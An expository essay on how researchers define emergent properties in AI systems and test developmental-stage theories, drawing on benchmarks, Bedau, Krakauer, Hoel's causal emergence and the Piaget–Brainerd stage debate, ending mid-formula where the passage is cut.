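# Defining Emergent Properties in AI Systems and Testing Theories of Developmental Stages

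## What claims of emergence and lists of stages assert

In AI research, an emergent property is one that researchers report in a system but do not find in its parts, in smaller versions of it, or earlier in its training. Definitions differ in which of these comparisons they use. People have called arithmetic, introspection and self-awareness emergent. Some also arrange such properties in a developmental taxonomy, a list of properties or stages that AI systems pass through, usually in a fixed order. For example, *AI Generations* (2025) describes a progression from "Information AI" through "Agentic AI" and "Physical AI" to a speculative fourth generation, "Conscious AI", in which self-aware systems might appear.

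A list of stages may be only a description of some things that AI systems do, or it may be a theory about how every system develops. The two require very different evidence, and knowing how developers make a language model and how researchers test one helps explain why.

### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which can number in the billions or trillions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the parameters start as random numbers. An algorithm then adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Programmers choose the structure and the training procedure, but they don't write in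 the rules of grammar, and they learn what the finished model can do by trying it out. In that loose sense every ability of a language model is emergent, as CSET points out, so people who argue about emergence usually use the word more narrowly, for an ability that appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

In pre-training, developers adjust a model on huge quantities of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples or by rewarding good answers. Then they connect it to other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat interface with web access. A property can appear at any of these points. A model that fails a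 task alone may manage it once a developer adds a memory or lets it write out intermediate steps, so a claim that "the AI" has reached some stage is incomplete unless it specifies the setup that was tested.

Scale is the size of a model or of its training, measured in parameters, data or computation. Researchers compare separate models of different sizes to find out whether a property appears with scale. They compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model at successive points in training, to find out when it appears during training. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models for both purposes. Each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps and one for every thousand steps up to 143,000. A small model is not an early stage of a large one, because it has finished its own training and its size is fixed, but the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

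Training results also depend partly on chance. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so different seeds give independent runs of the same recipe. Repeat runs are rare because they are expensive. The *Pythia* researchers trained one copy of each model after estimating that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million US dollars in computation. Later, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine seeds for each of five small model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs stood out. Individual answers varied more. On two sets of science questions, models that differed only in their seed agreed at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The point at which an ability appears in a single run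 may therefore not hold for other runs of the same recipe.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and a metric is the rule that turns answers into a score. If a model answers 578 instead of 579 for 214 plus 365, it scores zero under an all-or-nothing metric and two thirds under one that credits each correct digit. CSET describes how performance on three-digit addition seemed to jump under a strict metric and improve smoothly under a more lenient one. The onset of a property, meaning the first measured point at which a system meets the definition, therefore depends on the researcher's choice of metric, pass mark and checkpoint spacing.

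### Defining a property by a procedure

No one can date the onset of self-awareness without a procedure for deciding whether a system has it. An operational definition supplies that procedure by stating what to do and which result counts. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke, so he had to work out what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. In 1927 he concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) takes as the core of the doctrine. Bridgman's favourite example was length. One measures a football pitch with a ruler and the distance to the moon with the travel time of light. He held that these were strictly two concepts, and that scientists could keep one name for them only if the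 two procedures gave the same number wherever both could be used.

The psychologist Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. Anyone with a clock can apply this definition, but it leaves out the desire to eat. A sick rat may not want food even after a day without it.

For an AI example, take the measure of "self-image" that Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, gave to 18 language models. The tester asks the same personal question ten times, such as which ice cream the model likes best, then works out the share of each distinct answer, squares the shares and adds them up. Ten votes for vanilla give 1. Five for vanilla and five for chocolate give 0.5, and ten different flavours give 0.1. As a procedure this is admirably clear. Whether it measures a self-image is less so. Operators can set how much randomness goes into a model's choice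 of words, and with the randomness off, a model would repeat itself and score 1 with no image of anything. (The benchmark's authors left some randomness on for their ordinary, non-reasoning models.)

A strict follower of Bridgman cannot raise that doubt, because if the test is the whole meaning of the concept, the test is automatically valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Bridgman's view to the philosopher Donald Gillies. Psychologists avoided the problem by treating operational definitions as provisional. On their view, self-awareness is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports that inference. For language-model benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) includes as part of that evidence that scores should correlate with scores on tests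 of similar things and not with scores on tests of different things. A single measure cannot meet that standard because there are no other scores to compare it with.

*AwarenessBench* tests "self-awareness" in three ways besides the ice-cream questions. The model must judge which problems it can solve, recognise what is impossible for a language model (such as charming someone with its good looks) and pick out text that it probably wrote. Most of the benchmark's scores rise together from weaker models to stronger ones, but the self-image score tends to fall as the overall score rises. A researcher who used only the self-image score would report that models become less self-aware as they improve.

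Published conclusions differ in the same way. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) claims that self-awareness has emerged in AI, on the ground that models play a strategic game differently when told that their opponents are like them. *Know Thyself?* (2025) treats recognizing one's own text as a test of self-awareness and reports that models lack this ability. The two results are compatible because they come from different sets of operations, and Bridgman would have insisted on a separate name for the concept each set defines.

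One remedy is to choose a name that covers only what the procedure measures. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) narrows "LLM selfhood" to "self-referential response consistency", which is much harder to misread. This matters because familiar words raise expectations. People expect someone who reasons well to have a good memory and broad knowledge too, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that they carry those expectations over to models. Familiar tests raise expectations too. Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test with chimpanzees in 1970, and robotics researchers have since borrowed it, but they often simplify it or give the machine strong prior knowledge. *MirrorBench* (2026) observes that this relaxes the conditions that made the test valid.

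### Four claims that one list can make

Suppose someone publishes the following list for language models.

1. Adding: the model adds three-digit numbers.
2. Checking: it finds the mistake in someone else's sum.
3. Self-rating: it estimates how likely its own answer is to be right.

At minimum, the author is claiming that these properties exist. Evidence for that comes from testing finished models on new items, with controls for simpler ways to pass. For example, a model might rate its own answers quite accurately just by giving low marks to its answers on long sums, without having learned anything about itself.

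The author may also claim that the three are distinct. That claim could be false even if every model passes every test. A model might check a sum by doing it again and comparing the results, in which case "adding" and "checking" would be two names for one ability. To show that they are distinct, one would look for models that add well but check badly, or damage one ability and see whether the other remains.

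A list of stages may also claim an invariant order, in which every system acquires adding before checking and checking before self-rating. Tests on finished models cannot settle this claim. Testing it requires checkpoints from many runs, with several seeds, model sizes and mixtures of training data. The pass marks must also be comparable, because a researcher who set 50% for adding and 90% for checking could make adding appear to come first even if it didn't.

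The boldest is the prerequisite claim, that a model cannot check sums unless it can add. Researchers can test this by removing the ability to add from a trained model and seeing whether it can still check, or by training a model on material that teaches checking without adding. If either model can check without being able to add, the claim is false, even if every ordinary model learned to add first. A perfectly regular order would not prove the claim, because models may learn to add earlier only because ordinary text contains more plain sums than corrected ones.

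Existing studies support some of these claims but not others. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation either as the model's own message or as someone else's. In 13 of 25 models, the internal representations distinguished the model's own message, a difference they call a self-index. Seven models, all among those 13, could also say when asked that the message was theirs. This is fair evidence that both properties exist and that the index can occur without recognition. Li and colleagues then edited the index in six of the seven models, and each stopped identifying its own messages as its own. Equally small random edits had much less effect, and arithmetic stayed intact. This is causal evidence that recognition requires the index, although the claim also rests partly on logic, since a model cannot answer differently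 about two messages that it represents identically. Li and colleagues tested only fully trained models, so their results don't show which property appears first in training.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models through training to compare the order in which they learned 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running". The orders were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be an identical order. This held only when a task counted as learned once the model reached a fixed accuracy, not when it reached a set fraction of its own best score. Liu and colleagues built some of the tasks by combining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", so those tasks had known prerequisites. Nobody has built introspection out of known parts, so its prerequisites can't be known in this way.

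Other papers simply assert the prerequisite claim. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) states that higher-order capabilities "cannot emerge without foundational lower-order competencies", partly on the basis of Bloom's taxonomy, which educators devised for human learning. The taxonomy gives a reason to test the claim in AI models, but it is not based on observations of them.

### Stages and levels

A claim about stages can be false, but levels are chosen. Caterpillar, pupa and butterfly are stages, so someone who says that a certain insect skips the pupa may be wrong. The weight classes in boxing are levels. No discovery could refute the upper limit for a middleweight, because boxing officials chose it, and people can object only that it makes for bad fights.

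Lists of AI properties likewise describe either stages or levels. A stage is a period or condition in which several properties supposedly occur together and differ in kind from what came before. If the properties come and go separately, there is no such stage, so a theory of stages can be wrong, provided its author says in advance what would count against it. A level is a band on an agreed scale. It cannot be false, but it is useless if it is vague or groups cases that need different treatment.

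SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into six levels, from no automation to full automation. The important line for determining who is driving falls between level 2, where the human still performs part of the driving task, and level 3, where the system performs all of it. The summary sheet, *Automated driving*, adds that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". The 2024 "Levels of AGI" scheme also draws its lines by convention. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the scheme's upper bands begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A system need not change internally when it passes the 90th percentile, and the 85th would have served about as well.

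Numbered levels lead readers to expect that systems will reach them one at a time, in order. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts abilities into three layers, partly by the order in which children acquire them, but avoids this implication by expressly declining to claim that language models develop through fixed human stages. Current systems also give little reason to expect such an orderly progression. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because they excel at difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

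### Forecasts and safeguards

These distinctions matter because people also use the lists to draw conclusions about systems that no one has fully tested. If a system has the third property on a list, they may expect it to gain the fourth next, which assumes an invariant order. They may also decide that nobody needs to worry about the fourth property in a system that lacks the third. This second inference depends on the prerequisite claim and is more dangerous to get wrong, because a laboratory that relies on it may skip the test that would have found the problem. A set of levels supports neither inference, but it can trigger a rule, such as extra security for any model that passes a given score, and that rule works without a theory of development.

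The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable. CSET describes a forecasting competition in which researchers in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks the following year, though their next round of predictions was much better.

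Reassurance is also weak because it depends on a property being absent. CSET notes that tests can usually show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Researchers found only after training some models that asking them to think step by step made them much better at mathematics. A property that seems to be missing may appear with a better prompt, in which case the inference from its absence fails even if the prerequisite claim is true.

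*AwarenessBench* proposes a safeguard of this kind, in which safety reviewers treat two of the 15 measured functions as "sentinel" indicators: the stability of a model's self-image, and its ability to say which facts it used in solving a problem. A high score might be a good reason to look harder, but a low score would be reassuring only if the dangers of concern, such as power-seeking, could not arise without these functions. One set of scores for each of 18 finished models cannot show that. Until someone shows it, reviewers have to test for the dangerous behaviour itself.

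## Definitions of emergence and what each one measures

The philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" in the 1870s and tied it to a claim about order. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes his view that each stage of evolution grows out of the one before, so that "no transposition of stages is possible". Modern definitions keep the idea that something new appears but drop the fixed order, so evidence that properties are emergent does not show that they appear in a fixed order.

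These definitions share the idea that a whole can have a property that its parts lack. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, but a gold atom is not. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, treats this novelty as the defining feature. In this loose sense, everything a language model does is emergent. The five definitions below are meant to be more selective, and each requires a different measurement.

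### Absent in small models, present in large ones

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it, larger ones have it, and it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti and colleagues say this is the definition academic papers use most, and they credit Wei and colleagues with a catalogue of 137 such abilities. To apply the definition, a researcher gives the same test to models of several sizes and plots their scores against size. Typically, the score stays near chance up to a certain size, then rises well above it.

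An ability is not emergent in this sense if a smaller model can pass the test, perhaps with a better prompt, or if someone can correctly forecast the large model's score by fitting a curve to the small models' scores.

The requirement of unpredictability is hard to apply, though. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Emergent Properties* (2025) that no one can know that a property is unpredictable, only that people cannot currently predict it. An ability could stop being emergent without any change in the models if someone found a better forecasting method. Researchers also dispute how many of the catalogued jumps come from the choice of metric.

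### Not explicitly trained for

Other researchers call an ability emergent if developers did not explicitly train the model to have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) found this usage in studies of numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. Berti and colleagues describe a related habit of applying the word to everything a model picks up implicitly while learning to predict the next token.

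A researcher has to examine the training data and the goals that developers set to determine whether an ability is emergent in this sense; testing the finished model is not enough. If the developers included worked examples of the task, or rewarded the model for doing it, the ability is not emergent. Outsiders can seldom check this, because developers rarely disclose what is in the data.

The word "explicitly" is also ambiguous. A developer who trains a model on web pages containing thousands of exam questions with answers may not intend to teach exam technique, but the training still gives the model plenty of practice. Krakauer and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary language acts as a kind of programming language, so that training on enough of it implicitly programs a model to do arithmetic and many other tasks. If that is right, very few abilities may be emergent in this sense.

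### Derivable only by running the system

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from a system's parts and their interactions, but the only way to derive it is to simulate the system step by step. This definition applies even to systems whose rules are completely known.

A well-known example is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on an endless grid of initially white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and steps forward. For about 10,000 steps its trail looks disordered, and then it begins to build a straight diagonal road. People discovered the road by running the program, whereas a formula can give a thrown ball's landing point without following its flight moment by moment.

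Researchers can test for weak emergence by looking for a shortcut like the formula for the ball. Finding one shows that the property is not weakly emergent, but failing to find one proves much less, because a shortcut may exist that no one has thought of. Shalizi makes the same point about prediction.

Some authors use "weak emergence" more broadly. *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Kim, 2024) applies it to the predictive capacity of neural networks because that capacity comes entirely from the numbers in the network and the rules for combining them. Similarly, a building provides shelter although no single brick does. In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole would have causal powers that its parts do not supply. Kim makes a fair case against treating AI abilities as magic, but this broader sense covers all of them, so it cannot distinguish one from another.

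### A shorter description that still predicts

In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that each level of complexity has new properties that scientists cannot understand by simple extrapolation from a few particles. For instance, engineers design water pipes without tracking molecules, because fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

Krakauer and colleagues apply this tradition to language models. At minimum, they require a coarse-graining, which groups many detailed states into a few variables, and the resulting description must be much shorter than the detailed one and still predict what the system does. The coarse variables then "screen off" the details, meaning that learning the details adds little once you know the variables. Shalizi offers a calculable version, in which one set of variables emerges from another if it is a function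 of the other and can be predicted more efficiently, with efficiency defined by information theory.

For a language model, the details are its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To show that an ability is emergent, a researcher has to find a few internal variables that predict the behaviour. If the best prediction requires tracking nearly all the weights, the ability is not emergent, however impressive it is.

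Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and apply the term when at least some of them hold.

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description, as when enough molecules together behave as a fluid.
2. Criticality: the system reorganises rapidly at some value of a controlling quantity, as water does when it freezes.
3. Compression: the system forms a compact internal model and uses it to do its task better.
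4. Novel bases: the system finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent everything it needs, much as a screen makes its colours from red, green and blue.
5. Generalization: an ability that arose on one task also works on different ones. In the brain, groups of neurons that map physical space also help to process information that is not spatial.

Because the definition requires only "at least some" of the items on the list, whether something counts as emergent depends mostly on the minimum requirement. OthelloGPT is a good test of that requirement. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and then found representations of the board inside it. Scaling played no part, but this could be emergence through compression. Krakauer and colleagues don't go as far as calling it that, for two reasons. A later study described the internal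 model as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules, which is not very compact. The evidence that the network used its representations of the board to predict moves was also weak.

Their other distinction concerns where a system's structure comes from. In a "knowledge-out" system, simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz generates a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the structure comes from a complex environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit a huge amount of human writing, so an impressive ability may simply reflect that writing.

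Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. Evolution shaped each bird in a flock, but the flock avoids obstacles as a unit because each bird keeps from crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them. Researchers can identify both this local mechanism and its global result. Krakauer and colleagues want both identified in language models too, but a benchmark score measures only the global result.

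This is why they give little weight to sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues summarize this position by calling an abrupt curve "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense. Fluid dynamics qualifies as emergent because it gives a better description, even without a sudden change. Ordinary engineering can produce jumps without emergence, as when a program fails every test until the programmer adds the last loop and then passes them all.

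Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the popular comparison of a jump in scores to water freezing. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters with a large body of text. A jump in accuracy also doesn't show that anything inside the network has reorganised. McKenzie, writing about emergence in general, likewise finds that no one has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

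### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues claim that a coarse description of a system can be more informative about causes than a complete one. To calculate their measure, effective information, one puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and works out how much information the chosen state gives about what happens next. Intervening in this way matters because one thing can predict another without causing it. In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel gives the example that swimwear sales in June may predict air conditioner sales in July.

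*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) analyzes a system with four states. Each of the first three is equally likely to lead to any of those three, including itself, and the fourth always leads to itself. The first three states are like a kitchen, hall and bedroom that a cat wanders among from hour to hour. The fourth is like a locked shed, where the cat stays if someone puts it there.

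Suppose an experimenter puts the cat in each of the four places equally often. Averaged over all the trials, the cat is equally likely to be in any of the four an hour later. Knowing where it started narrows down where it is likely to be, and the amount of narrowing is the information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

| Starting place | Place one hour later | Possibilities left | Information |
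|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Kitchen, hall or bedroom | 3 of 4 | log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits |
| Hall | Kitchen, hall or bedroom | 3 of 4 | log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits |
| Bedroom | Kitchen, hall or bedroom | 3 of 4 | log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits |
| Shed | Shed | 1 of 4 | log₂(4) = 2 bits |

The effective information is the average of the last column, (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, or about 0.81 bits. In the general formula, each state contributes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the outcomes that follow that state differ from the outcomes of all states pooled together.

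The same cat can also be described with only two states, "in the house" and "in the shed". The experimenter chooses each equally often, and each start leaves only one of two possible next states, so the effective information is exactly 1 bit. This is about 0.19 bits more than in the fine description, and the difference is the causal emergence. Hoel compares it to sending messages over a noisy line, where two signals that the receiver never confuses can carry more information than four that get confused.

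Causal emergence can also occur without randomness. In Hoel's example of six deterministic logic gates, the detailed description gives 2.43 bits and the best coarse one gives 3, because the coarse description groups states that lead to the same result. Showing that a system has no causal emergence requires showing that no grouping gives more bits than the full description. If the cat walked a fixed circuit through all four places, the full description would give 2 bits, and a description with two states could give at most 1.

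The main objection is that the result depends on the experimenter's schedule, meaning how often the experimenter chooses each state. The cat goes into the shed a quarter of the time in the fine calculation but half the time in the coarse one. If the experimenter applies the coarse schedule to the fine description, with the shed half the time and each room of the house a sixth of the time, the fine description also gives exactly 1 bit. With the shed at a quarter in both calculations, both give 0.81 bits. The coarse description's advantage therefore came entirely from the change in schedule. This is true in general, because grouping states cannot add information of this kind while the schedule stays the same.

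Hoel defends equal interventions by comparing them to a randomised trial, in which the researcher assigns treatments instead of observing who takes them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, similarly argue that a uniform schedule makes the score depend only on how the system works and not on which states are common. This is a good reason to use some fixed schedule, but it gives less support to one that changes when the description changes. Hoel adds that natural disturbances to some systems may follow a pattern that fits a coarse description, but researchers would have to check this for each system.

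In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel tried other measures of causation and three different schedules. They found causal emergence in every case except average effective information with each state weighted by how often it actually occurs. They acknowledge that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised this case as a possible criticism, and reply that some individual transitions still show causal emergence.

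*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) grants that the old measure required uniform interventions and builds a new theory on two simpler quantities. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is high when the effect rarely happens without the cause. If the cat is put in the kitchen, the probability that it will be in the hall an hour later is one third, while if it is put in the house, it is certain to be in the house an hour later. These two probabilities are the same under any schedule of interventions, so the reply is partly convincing. But part of the increase in sufficiency comes from choosing a less specific effect, since the cat is more likely to be somewhere in the house than in the hall.

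These measures still depend on the schedule of interventions. Hoel gives all states equal weight when averaging these quantities in the worked examples, and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) also builds in uniform interventions. Anyone who reports causal emergence should therefore report whether it holds under a different schedule.

Grouping states can also hide differences between them. In another of Hoel's examples, effective information is highest when seven states form one group, even though they lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. This is a problem for the same reason it is with total cholesterol, which combines types that affect the heart differently. The effect of raising the total depends on which type goes up.

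### Three-digit addition under the five definitions

Krakauer and colleagues cite figures from the survey by Berti and colleagues for a three-digit addition benchmark. A model with 6 billion parameters got about 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Whether addition is emergent here depends on the definition of emergence.

| Definition | What one must measure | Verdict on addition |
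|---|---|---|
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Scores at several sizes, and forecasts from the small models | Absent then present at a 50% pass mark; unpredictability uncertain |
| Not explicitly trained for | Training data and goals | Emergent if only the developers' goals count; otherwise unknown |
| Derivable only by running the system | Whether a shortcut exists | Emergent for now, until someone finds a shortcut |
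| A shorter description that still predicts | Variables inside the network | Not shown by these scores |
| Causal emergence | Effective information of fine and coarse descriptions | Not shown by these scores |

The definition by Wei and colleagues fits these figures best, but it is still arguable whether they meet it. Two three-digit numbers have about 1,800 possible totals, so a model guessing at random would be right less than 0.1% of the time. If any score above that counts, the smallest model may already have some of the ability.

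It is also unclear whether anyone could have predicted the 80% score. From only the two smaller models' scores, a forecaster would predict about 32% for the largest model if they assumed that each doubling in size adds the same number of percentage points. They would predict about 99% if they assumed that each doubling multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. The true score lies between these forecasts, and two data points are too few to justify preferring either method.

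The definition based on training has a different weakness. Developers trained models like these to predict text, not to add, though ordinary text contains sums. The definition doesn't explain why the largest model adds well and the smallest hardly at all, since nobody set out to teach either of them to add. If a developer put a million worked sums into the next model's training data, addition would no longer count as emergent in that model, even if it added in exactly the same way.

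Bedau's weak emergence and Krakauer and colleagues' compressed description can give opposite answers about whether an ability is emergent. Suppose researchers looked inside the largest model and found that it adds column by column and carries the one, as children learn to do. They could then work out its answers without running it. This would be excellent evidence of emergence for Krakauer and colleagues, but addition would no longer be weakly emergent for Bedau, because the method would be a shortcut. If the researchers instead found many special cases with no shorter description, both conclusions would be reversed.

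To measure causal emergence in a network, someone would have to define the network's states, intervene on them and compare possible ways of grouping them. Yuan and colleagues note that finding the best grouping becomes very difficult in large systems. Hoel's hand-worked examples have four or eight states, and a network with 175 billion parameters has far more.

### An attempt to reconcile the definitions

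Berti and colleagues argue that the definitions "disagree less about what emergence *is* than about where to look for it". They use the definition by Wei and colleagues to decide which abilities to survey, and the one by Krakauer and colleagues to judge how good the evidence is. They consider an ability most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it. To test for this, they propose asking whether a small circuit in the network tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit's state makes the remaining weights irrelevant for prediction. Researchers studying the inside of networks have begun to answer these questions for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 in the catalogue remain untested.

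This is a sensible way to organise research, because scores are easy to collect and can suggest which abilities are worth the extra work of examining a model's internals. But the definitions still differ on what emergence is. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a large enough model could memorise all the answers. If smaller models could not, and nobody had predicted the change, addition would be emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, even with no compact mechanism behind it. A tiny model with a compact procedure for carrying would satisfy all three of Berti and colleagues' questions, but Wei and colleagues would not count its ability as emergent, because a small model has it. So if a list uses "emergent" in one sense for addition and in another for self-awareness, the two entries are not comparable.

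## What a theory of stages predicts and how it could fail

The claim that emergent properties appear in groups and in a fixed order requires a theory of stages. Psychologists have argued for decades about one such theory, Jean Piaget's account of how children's thinking develops. Piaget held that every child passes through four stages: sensorimotor in infancy, preoperational from about age two, concrete-operational from about seven and formal-operational from about eleven. His best-known test checks for conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its shape changes. An adult pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one and asks whether there is still as much to drink. Preoperational children usually answer that there is more, because the water stands higher.

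### What Piaget's stages predict

Piaget insisted that his stages were real divisions in development, not ones that researchers draw for convenience. He proposed five criteria for showing this, which Brainerd (1978) examined one by one in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*. The most important is invariant order. Children in one country may reach a stage years later than children in another, but the order must be the same everywhere. Piaget also held that each stage builds on the one before and so requires it. In practice, researchers would test both claims by checking whether the earlier abilities always come first.

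The abilities that belong to one stage should also appear at about the same time, because Piaget traced them to a single underlying structure. The evidence counts against this prediction. Children conserve number and length early, quantity later and area very late, although the reasoning is supposedly the same. Piaget's followers call such a delay a horizontal décalage. Some concrete-operational abilities, such as putting things in order of size, appear during the preoperational stage, and others don't appear until the age of formal operations.

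A correlation between two abilities does not show that they arrive together. Kurt Fischer, a psychologist who wrote one of the replies printed with Brainerd's article, found that skill at classifying objects correlated at 0.88 with shoe size in children aged two to seven. Any two things that increase with age will correlate, and so will any two test scores that increase with the size of a language model.

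If stages are periods of stability, children should also develop in spurts, with slower periods in between. Brainerd thought such spurts would be good evidence for stages, because they would suggest a shared cause, such as a hormonal change or starting school. But the studies available in 1978 mostly showed gradual improvement.

Some evidence favoured Piaget. Herman Epstein, a biologist who also replied to Brainerd, described a study of children aged six to eleven with IQs of 160. Some had mental ages well into the teens, yet none showed formal operations until they were close to eleven. This suggests an age-related limit that high intelligence alone does not remove, although the evidence concerns the start of only one stage.

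In "Stage-Related Properties of Cognitive Development" (1971), the American psychologist John Flavell separated four ideas that are often combined in the word "stage": that thinking changes in kind, that it changes abruptly, that a stage's abilities arrive together and that they form a connected structure. Each can be true without the others. A child who learns to read, for example, gains a new kind of ability, but gradually. Flavell doubted that abilities arrive abruptly or together, and he suggested that a theory of stages could do without simultaneous arrival. In his reply to Brainerd, Thomas Berndt pointed out that a theorist who gives up simultaneous arrival needs some other evidence that a stage is a general condition of the child, and it was unclear what that evidence could be. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) similarly accepted that children's thinking has structures but questioned whether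 it has broad stages.

### An order that is true by definition

Brainerd mainly argues that the order in which children master some tasks needs no explanation because it could not have been otherwise. He calls an order a measurement sequence if each later task consists of the one before it plus something new. Multiplication, for example, is repeated addition. A researcher who tests many children on both should find some who can do neither, some who can only add and some who can do both. If a child seemed to multiply without being able to add, Brainerd would conclude that one of the tests had gone wrong. The same order would appear in every culture, but that would not be evidence for stages.

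Many of Piaget's sequences have this form. In his account of number, a child first learns to match two rows of objects one to one, and later understands that the rows still match after someone spreads one of them out. No child can understand that the rows still match without being able to match them, so finding that children learn matching first confirms only that the tests work.

The first section's list of adding, checking and self-rating has the same weakness if "checking" means doing the sum again and comparing the answers. If it means finding the mistake in someone else's sum, the definition doesn't settle whether adding or checking comes first. A model might catch some mistakes without being able to add, for instance by noticing that two even numbers can't have an odd total.

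Brainerd also objected to using stages as explanations. Saying that a baby sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage is circular if thumb-sucking is the only sign of that stage. He contrasted this with the stages by which salamander embryos begin to swim, where a biologist can examine the nervous system separately from the movements it is supposed to explain. Robert Ennis replied that this standard is too strict, because scientists used atoms and genes in explanations before anyone could measure them independently. Brainerd answered that genes belong to a different level from the traits they explain, whereas a stage is only the behaviour described in less detail.

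Fischer, who had defended a weaker idea of stages against Brainerd, later came close to agreeing with him on this point. In *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein argue that stages are descriptions, and that a theory should centre on principles that explain and predict what the stages describe. By that standard, saying that a language model checks sums because it has reached the checking stage does not explain why it checks them. Researchers could at least partly explain the checking by finding a mechanism for it inside the network that they can switch off.

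### Replies to the argument about definitions

Several psychologists replied that it is hard to know whether an order is true by definition. Berndt argued that a child who memorised the multiplication tables might be able to multiply before learning to add, so the order depends on how children actually multiply, which one can't determine by logic.

According to Brainerd, children have to conserve quantity before weight, because conserving weight means conserving quantity and also knowing how to use a pan balance. Ellen Markman invented a theory on which weight would come first. A child can put reshaped clay back on the balance and see that it weighs the same, but has no such simple way to check that the amount of clay is the same. Markman admitted that her theory was false, since children conserve quantity first. But if the opposite order is conceivable, the actual order is a discovery about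 children. Flavell suspected that the same order would appear among children who were all good at using scales. He added that if children had conserved weight first, someone would have claimed to prove that they had to.

Fischer also had evidence that an order which seems obvious from the tasks may be wrong. His laboratory asked preschool children to act out stories with dolls, and they could manage a story with three independent characters before they could manage one with only two. In another of his studies, children mastered a classification task at practically the same time as a simpler task that it contained.

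Marcel Kinsbourne also objected that a necessary order leaves the timing unexplained. A child must be four feet tall before being five feet tall, but this doesn't explain when or why children grow. Similarly, a child must know the alphabet to write, but a child who knows it may still lack the hand control.

Brainerd's argument still holds after these replies, but it applies to fewer cases than he thought. An order that is true by definition cannot support a theory of stages. To check whether an order is true by definition, researchers can try to describe a child or a model that has the later property without the earlier one. If the description makes sense, they can look for such a case.

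In his response, Brainerd raised a further problem about errors in testing. Let p be the share of children who have an ability, f the share of those without it who pass the test anyway, and m the share of those with it who fail. Then the pass rate is

p + (1 − p)f − pm.

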